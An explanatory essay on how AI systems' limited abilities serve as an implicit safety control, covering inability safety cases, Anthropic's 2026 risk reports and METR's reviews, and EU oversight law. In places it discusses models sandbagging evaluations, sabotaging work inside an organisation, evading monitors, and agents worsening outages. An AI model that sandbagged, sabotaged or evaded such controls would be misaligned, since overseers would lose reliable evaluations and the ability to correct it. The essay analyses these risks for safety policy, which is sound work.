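# AI weakness as an unacknowledged safety control

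## What does it mean for an AI's weakness to act as a safety control?

A safety control is anything that makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. Most familiar controls are deliberate, such as guard rails, circuit breakers, and second signatures on large payments. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also add controls deliberately. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run software that monitors their outputs, and restrict the files and accounts they can reach. But an AI system can also be safe, wholly or partly, because it is bad at something. For example, a model that cannot plan a cyberattack from start to finish will not carry one out, even if a user asks it to.

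Weakness is an unusual safety control because nobody built it and AI companies are working hard to remove it. It can still work well while it lasts. But people who rely on it without saying so, or without knowing it, have no reason to prepare a replacement.

### Capping harm and keeping people at work

An AI's weakness can protect people in two ways. It can limit harm when the AI, or a person using it, tries something dangerous and fails for lack of skill. It can also keep people working on whatever the AI gets wrong. Suppose a law firm uses a model that drafts contracts well but mishandles unusual clauses. A lawyer has to read and repair every draft, and while doing so she may notice that the contract as a whole is a bad deal for the client. The firm gets this supervision as a by-product of the repairs, even though it didn't hire her to supervise an AI.

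Need-based oversight is human involvement that happens only because the AI cannot finish the work without it. Required oversight is human involvement that a rule, a contract or a technical design demands however well the AI performs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives several examples of required oversight: the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, its General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by machines alone, and companies promise in their AI policies that a person reviews every output before it reaches a customer.

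Need-based and required oversight look the same from day to day, because in both a person corrects the AI's mistakes. They differ once the AI improves, when required oversight continues even though the need for it has gone. In software operations, human involvement can depend entirely on the AI failing. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a blog post that forecasts a type of accident, describes AI agents that try to repair an outage and make it worse. People get involved only after the repairs fail, either because the agents page someone or because someone notices, and agents that succeeded would page nobody. In this scenario, relying on need also means that the engineers arrive late, at a problem that was already too hard for the agents and that the agents have since complicated.

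According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

Much need-based oversight occurs on novel tasks. These have no close precedent or clear specification, so the worker must decide what a good result is. Anyone can check a standard office lease renewal against a checklist, but a worker drafting terms for an untried kind of business partnership must decide what the terms should achieve before anyone can check them. Human judgment often matters most in that decision. If a person is involved only because the AI handles such tasks poorly, then improving the AI removes the person from that decision.

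### Declared, implied and unnoticed reliance

People who rely on an AI's weakness may say so openly. The usual place for saying it is a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that an AI developer could put in one into four kinds:

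- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the AI could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause one but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system is safe.

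They expect developers to start with inability, because it is the argument that suits weak systems, and to move down this list as systems grow more powerful.

A proper inability argument takes a lot of work. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies either. The developer trains the model further on those tasks, for instance on human demonstrations, to make sure failure reflects a real lack of ability. If the model still fails, the developer must also argue that it will keep failing throughout the deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI are. Clymer and colleagues consider this last claim hard to justify. Users can make a model more capable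 by connecting it to other software (scaffolding), and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task.

Declaring all this lets the developer specify when the claim expires. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, plus some further training. Once the system improves beyond this allowance, the developer has to write a new case. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim it would be good enough for a real system.

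A rule or plan implicitly relies on an AI's weakness when it makes sense only if the AI is weak, though nobody has written that down. Buhl and colleagues found an example in the safety frameworks that four developers, including Anthropic, had published by 2024. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability above which the company will add safeguards, and assume that a model below the threshold poses no unacceptable risk. In a safety case, the developer would have to state and defend that assumption, which Buhl and colleagues see as one benefit of safety cases. Staffing plans can rely on weakness in the same way, even if they never mention safety. If a bank budgets for twelve people to complete the loan files its software cannot handle, it is assuming that the software will keep failing at about today's rate.

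Reliance can also go unnoticed. In these cases, no rule exists because the harm was never practical enough for anyone to propose one. Such reliance is hard to document in advance, but privacy law has a well-recorded history of it.

### The precedent of practical obscurity

For most of the twentieth century, a determined person could learn a great deal about a stranger from public records, but hardly anyone did, partly because the files sat in separate courthouses. Lawyers and archivists call the protection that such barriers gave to legally public information "practical obscurity". The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *practical obscurity* lists travel to see the record, the passage of time and the limits of indexing as barriers.

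The phrase comes up in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could withhold one man's "rap sheet", its summary of his arrests, charges and convictions, from a television journalist and a press-freedom group. The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people. The journalists reasonably argued that they wanted only matters of public record, so there was no privacy left to protect. The Court answered that there was a "vast difference" between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary of them in one place. It added that if the summary had been freely available, nobody would have needed a freedom-of-information request to get it.

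People's movements were protected in the same way. In *US v. Jones*, a 2012 U.S. Supreme Court case, police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the nine justices, observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for that long would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only for an unusually important investigation.

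In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour and a covert five-person team on foot costs $250. Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* reported that their figures ranged from up to $275 an hour for a covert pursuit by car to as little as four cents for tracking a phone, a drop of nearly 7,000 times. They proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a tracking method ten times cheaper than the previous one violates a person's expectation of privacy.

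The legal scholar Harry Surden gave the general account of this in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He distinguished explicit structural constraints, such as a fence built to keep people out, from latent ones, which are the effort and expense of doing something with the technology of the day. Society relies on both much as it relies on law. He argued that latent constraints go unnoticed because policymakers seldom ask what prevents an unwanted act as long as something does. The absence of a law therefore does not show that anyone decided to leave an interest unprotected. Similarly, if no rule requires a person in a process that AI could take over, someone may have judged the person unnecessary, or the question may never have arisen because the process could not run without one.

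Surden also explained why this protection is often lost abruptly. A speeding law only deters speeding, whereas a car that cannot exceed a set speed prevents it. A large enough practical barrier works like the limited car. While it holds, it can protect people better than a law would, but when technology lowers it, there may be no other protection in place. He advised policymakers to identify which barriers a new technology will lower and to add a second constraint before the technology spreads. The new constraint need not copy the old one in full, since a practical barrier blocks good uses along with bad. The labour of searching paper files put off historians as well as identity thieves, and a model too weak to help with a weapon may also be too weak to help with a medicine.

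The courts have mostly acted after the barrier was gone. Alito thought legislation might be the best answer to tracking, but noted that Congress and most states had passed no laws on satellite tracking devices. Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia obtained phone locations from Google, which logged a phone's position roughly every two minutes. The U.S. Supreme Court did not establish that this was a search under the Constitution until seven years later, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The vote was 6–3, and the ruling did not ban the practice, as Macdonald (2026) pointed out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*.

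The parallel with AI is imperfect because the loss of an AI's weakness is harder to predict than the loss of practical obscurity was. Anyone can work out the cost of tailing a car from salaries and petrol prices, but an AI's abilities have to be found by testing, and the testers may miss some.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much a single weakness can be carrying. Take the risk from an AI system as the product of three probabilities:

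risk = chance of a harmful attempt or error × chance the AI can carry it through × chance nothing else stops it

Each probability assumes that the events before it in the formula have happened. With invented figures, the results look like this:

| Situation | Attempt or error | AI can carry it through | Nothing else stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, no other barrier | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
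| Able AI, no other barrier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Able AI, barrier that stops 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The weak system looks very safe, with a risk of one in ten thousand. Only the AI's ability changes in the next row, and the risk is five hundred times higher. A separate barrier that stops nine in ten attempts helps, but leaves the risk fifty times higher than the weak system's. To bring the risk back to one in ten thousand, the barrier would have to stop 99.8% of attempts, or the developer would have to make harmful attempts and errors five hundred times rarer.

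Three of the four arguments from Clymer and colleagues correspond to terms in the formula. An inability argument is about the middle probability, a trustworthiness argument is about the chance of an attempt, and a control argument is about the chance that nothing else stops it. The fourth, deference, is about whose estimates of these probabilities to believe. Control arguments also depend on the AI being unable to evade the controls, so a barrier that stopped 90% of a weak system's attempts might stop far fewer of a strong one's. This makes the table's last row questionable, because it has the barrier stopping 90% of attempts by an able AI.

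Need-based oversight makes the jump larger, because the improvement that makes the AI more capable also removes the people who were finishing its work. Suppose those people would have caught 90% of harmful actions, making the starting risk 0.00001. If the AI's ability rises to 0.5 and the people leave because they are no longer needed, the risk rises to 0.05, five thousand times higher.

### The "tomorrow" test

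We can expose reliance on an AI's weakness by asking which human steps would still happen if the AI matched the best human at the task tomorrow, and what would make them happen.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky proposed imagining that an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would then do harm, its designers should treat that as a bug now, however remote the scenario. He compared this to finding that a rocket's engines would explode during a rare alignment of planets, a flaw that any competent engineer would take seriously even if the alignment was a century away. He argued that guesses about what an AI cannot do should not be "load-bearing premises" of its safety, though they could be part of a second line of defence. In one of his examples, programmers watch for sudden gains in power and can press a pause button.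 This works only if they can react quickly enough to any gain. He preferred a system that pauses itself whenever it acquires a new ability and waits for a programmer's approval.

That is a very demanding standard for today's systems. Meeting it would require something close to a trustworthiness argument that holds at any level of power, and Clymer and colleagues think such arguments will probably need fundamental research advances even for advanced AI. The "tomorrow" test assumes only human-level skill at one task, and an evaluator can answer it by looking at how an organisation runs, without settling what the AI would do with unlimited power.

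If the agents that repair outages were as good as the best engineer, no human would be involved, because people step in only when the agents fail. If instead the agents' accounts could not change a live system until an engineer approved, the approval would still happen, because the access settings would require it. A company's promise that a person reviews every output would also survive, but only while the company kept the policy, and a manager may be able to drop a policy more easily than anyone could repeal a law.

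The law firm is less clear-cut. Its lawyer reads the drafts because they contain mistakes, so she would lose that reason if the drafts were faultless. If the firm's rules also require her signature, she would keep signing, but that requirement alone would not keep her reading.

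## Which AI companies' safety arguments rest on what their models cannot do?

In early 2025, most of the leading companies relied on their models' weakness as a safety argument, usually without writing it down. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer news article from that time, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that developers implicitly used low benchmark scores to justify their releases. They reasoned that a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published detailed safety arguments based on what its models cannot do, in February 2026 and again in August. METR reviewed the part about automated research both times, so outsiders can follow that argument through a year in which the models kept improving.

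### Building the argument

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which it wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The template uses computer hacking as its example, but the institute expects the method to work in other areas.

The writer starts with the harm and splits the overall risk into "risk models". Each one consists of an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The writer needs to analyze only the easiest risk models in full, because a system that fails at those is very unlikely to manage the harder ones.

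The writer next considers the capability that the harm would require, translating each risk model into proxy tasks. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experts or baseline experiments have to support the link between the exercise and the real attack.

The writer then picks a test. It can run automatically, with or without human oversight, or compare people who have the AI's help with people who don't. In each case the writer must explain why a low score reflects low ability. The score could also be low because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

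The remaining factor is the margin between the test result and the level at which the system would count as dangerous. The institute considers the template a good argument for systems far below that level. As the margin narrows, the institute becomes less sure that the test represents the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model isn't sandbagging. Developers of stronger systems will therefore also need to argue from safeguards. They will usually still need to claim some inability, for instance that the system could not intentionally cause the harm itself while the safeguards prevent human misuse.

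In one of Anthropic's own trials, the margin below its threshold was much smaller with the stronger of two models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes giving people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, or 70%, which is higher than the measured score but within its margin of error. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, people scored 42%, give or take 11 points, which is clearly below the threshold.

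All the participants in the Opus 4 trial still made critical mistakes, but Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 with what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include real-time conversation filters and stronger defences against theft of the model. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter ASL-2 protections.

### February 2026: "very low" risk from automated research

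Anthropic's February report covered four catastrophic risks. For all four, its reasoning relied at least partly on the models' limited abilities, and for two it relied on them almost entirely.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 | Main grounds for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model working inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible | Tests for harmful goals, monitoring, limited abilities |
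| Automated research and development | Very low | Limited abilities |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards on stronger models, limited abilities of weaker ones |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Limited abilities |

In automated research and development, AI does or greatly speeds up the work of research teams. Anthropic considered it the risk most likely to transform the world. A country or company with a sudden technological lead could upset the balance of power, and an AI with dangerous goals could use the new technology itself. If AI automated AI research, progress could accelerate so sharply that many other dangers would arise at once.

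Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, very low "due to the capability limitations noted above". As mitigations, it listed continued monitoring of research ability and continued checks for dangerous goals. By monitoring ability, a company can learn when its models have become too capable for this argument to hold, but monitoring does not stop a capable model from causing harm.

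The evidence was already thin in places. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of a standard software set. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in an internal machine-learning set, so that evaluation was saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement. A second internal set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic researchers had worked on. Its designer judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

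The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months and with better supporting software, Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage itself through week-long ambiguous tasks, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, lacked taste, and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. These weaknesses matter on novel tasks, but Anthropic thought the model might already be approaching the level of an entry-level researcher on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria.

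In the sabotage section of the same report, Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing what they did. It would consider serious sabotage highly plausible if models routinely ran large technical workflows with very little oversight. The company expected that models as able as its own research scientists would probably work that way. It therefore expected human review to shrink as models became more able, unless there was a reason to keep reviewers other than the models needing their help.

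Anthropic also cited the models' limited ability to reason silently as one reason it thought sabotage was unlikely. Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful check only while the model has to write down its thinking to do difficult work.

### Why METR agreed with a case it found inadequate

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on the survey because most of the automated tests had saturated. The review lists many problems with that survey.

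Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can bias the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

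The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%, so they couldn't support a conclusion of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also disliked the framing, because staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers gave it another reason to doubt the answers, as they had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

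METR's deeper objection was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, when much of the danger could arrive before full automation. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even if AI could not replace the researchers.

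METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It relied mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This reasoning is sensible for a model that is already out, but it's less useful to a company deciding whether to release one, because a new model hasn't had months of public use.

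The review process was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication. METR hopes future reviews will not include this power. Anthropic did not use it and made no redactions.

### Summer 2026: the tests stop measuring

The argument became harder to support with each new model. In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but it was less confident in this than it had been for any earlier model. This account comes from *Autonomy Threat Models*, which summarizes the model's system card (the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a release).

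In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper bound on its ability, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. In the system card, Anthropic in turn cited METR's testing as consistent with its own view that the model was "well below" its human engineers, so the two assessments were not fully independent.

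Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covered the period to 15 July, now rated the risk from automated research as "low", and the company said it was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the reason was that the company's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a new Anthropic benchmark on which models have to find the root causes of past technical problems at the company. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. He reported that Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3% of the rest, and an unreleased system called Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic estimated that a model able to substitute for its whole research staff would score about 85%, which restored a measurable margin of about 22 points above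 Model 2. Like the earlier 0.6 threshold, the 85% threshold is the company's own estimate, and diagnosing a known problem is a much better-specified job than deciding what to research. In Mowshowitz's reading, staff opinion had also shifted, and substantial numbers of engineers now thought that AI might replace junior employees within several months.

By this time Anthropic's policy defined its threshold in two ways. A model meets the substitution test if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company meets the acceleration test if AI helps double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not double progress, because extra effort brings diminishing returns.

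In its public report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The unredacted report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two seemed "plausible".

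METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. That is practically the same as 2.0, so a reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" could easily have overestimated the remaining margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

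### November 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to warn investors of risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the warnings in successive versions. On 26 October, the company wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

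A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card concerns a single model, which did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff, while the prospectus concerns the company's pace across models. The policy's acceleration test applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling.

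Allowing for expectations is a sensible precaution, because a benchmark result can only show an acceleration in research that has already happened. It also changes the argument a good deal. In February, Anthropic treated the current model's weakness as enough reason to call the risk very low. By November, it accepted that the company as a whole could cross the line while a model still fell well short of its researchers. METR had pointed out this gap in the reasoning in April.

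Five days before the amendment, METR had published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, but did not ask to try unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This estimate is directly relevant to the threshold, which requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

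The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It is unclear how far any of this carries over to open-ended work. People at METR disagreed about what the findings implied. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report and Anthropic's policy together and thought the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

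Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November determination depends on. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The November conclusion was more alarming than the one in February, but outsiders could see less of the reasoning behind it than they could in February, when they were able to read the survey results and find the flaws.

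Better public tests may not fill the gap. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also depend on showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and they use similar evidence. In early 2025 OpenAI was assessing biological risk partly with LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions. Two months after the benchmark came out in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score on such a test removes the reassurance that a low score had provided, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous or show how dangerous it is.

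In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its policy. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra was dangerous, and Anthropic had followed the same rule in 2025 with Opus 4 and biological weapons. Anthropic was more lenient in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 line. The test could no longer rule out the ability, so the company used a staff survey to do so instead.

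The AI Security Institute noted that Google DeepMind has proposed using safety cases for future systems under its Frontier Safety Framework. Safety cases could make the company's reliance on its models' weakness easier to see, because it would have to defend its thresholds and critics could object to a particular step. How much that helps depends on whether the company publishes them, as Anthropic's redactions show.

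### Did the promised safeguards arrive on time?

Anthropic introduced its protections against biological misuse on schedule in May 2025, before any test had shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but they were less complete than the company believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's weapons filters were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, pointed out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. When a company replaces weakness with a safeguard, somebody has to verify that the safeguard is running, which isn't necessary when the model is unable to do the task.

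For automated research the order of events was worse. The August report listed four things that Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold:

- ambitious research projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models;
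- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, including study of the model's internal workings;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward programmes together.

The logging system would be a form of required oversight, and Anthropic particularly needs one. The company warned in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of its work. Claude already wrote most of the code that the company put into production.

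Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing the whole list, and would not be safe enough even if it did. Three months later, the company declared in a filing that the threshold had been met, but said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Two days afterwards, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The completed safeguards had not yet appeared on the public record, though some of the work may have been finished without publicity. Because the declaration was based on expected models, Anthropic may also have had some time before those models exist.

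In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, so crossing the threshold no longer obliges it to stop, even if it is not ready. Its policy now separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concluded from the October prospectus that the company would accept embedded outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A serious argument for this position is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

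Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but since the August report it has covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model could give significant help long before it could replace an expert, so the new wording makes it easier to argue that a model falls below the threshold. Anthropic also revised its automated-research threshold between the two reports. Mowshowitz did not object to that revision, but he criticised the general practice. He expects companies to reword a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, particularly with a release pending. He also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with sensible recent decisions about which models to release. For example,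 Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although it used the model heavily internally.

### A forecast from early 2025

In the same Transformer article that quoted Chan, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about known biological weapons within months, when Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the danger from Opus 4. His forecast was too early for automated research, where Anthropic was still making the argument in February 2026 and METR still accepted its conclusion in April. Anthropic stopped claiming to be below that threshold only in November, nearly two years after the forecast. The argument about hacking failed between these two, when OpenAI could not rule out critical ability in August. Anthropic was still arguing in June 2026 that Mythos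 5 fell short of its threshold for new biological weapons.

Shlegeris spoke of arguments failing because models became capable of the dangerous things. In Anthropic's case the tests failed first, and for months the company and its reviewers kept a conclusion they could no longer properly demonstrate. METR accepted that conclusion based on trends, public experience and private data, and the conclusion may well have been correct each time.

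The replacement Shlegeris favoured works like bank security, which assumes that a few tellers will be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. Testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures, help it plan how to do so, and see whether the measures hold. Chan said at the time that the field was "not at all" ready to depend on such tests.

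## Which laws and workplace rules keep people involved because AI makes mistakes?

Laws are harder to change than Anthropic's own thresholds, and several laws and workplace rules already require a person to be involved when an AI system helps make a serious decision. How long such a rule lasts will depend partly on why people wrote it. If they wrote it because AI makes mistakes, more reliable AI weakens the reason for it, and whoever pays for the human step will want to drop it. More reliable AI changes much less if the rule was meant to make somebody answer for the decision, or to let the person affected put their case to another human.

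When we apply the "tomorrow" test here, we therefore have to ask whether the human step would still happen and also whether the stated reason for it would still make sense.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. "High-risk" uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. It obliges providers, the companies that develop them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the July 2026 text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to:

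- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

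Article 14 requires that the overseer be *able* to do all these things, but it does not generally oblige anyone to examine each decision. In some settings, a company might therefore comply by having one person watch a stream of automated decisions and rarely intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distant camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

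Article 14 passes the first half of the test because the duty depends on what the system is used for, so a hiring system that never made a mistake would still need an overseer who could stop it. The overseer might have less to do, though. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a provider could argue that a more accurate system carries less risk. A regulator could reply that companies also give better systems more autonomy, which calls for more oversight.

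The reason for the oversight duty would weaken if AI systems made fewer mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Most of the abilities it lists for overseers concern failures by the system or by the person reading its output. The double check on biometric matches is the clearest example, since a second reader would add little if there were no false matches to catch. But an accurate system can also harm fundamental rights, as when face recognition correctly identifies everyone at a lawful protest. An overseer could reject the output in that situation, but Article 14 gives no guidance on when to do so.

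None of this binds anyone yet. The oversight duty for stand-alone high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, not to better AI.

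The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of AI that ranks job applications has been delayed until December 2027. Until then, people review these rankings because the software can't do the job alone, because the employer wants a reviewer, or because another law requires one. If the software improves enough before the requirement takes effect, employers may let their reviewers go and then have to find new ones. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, describes companies that have already brought back senior staff as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also complains that nobody has said who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement.

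Lawmakers have meanwhile relaxed a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but after the amendment they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Act also requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context, which also cause the bias.

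### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a lender refuses a loan. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. An organisation that relies on either of these exceptions must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

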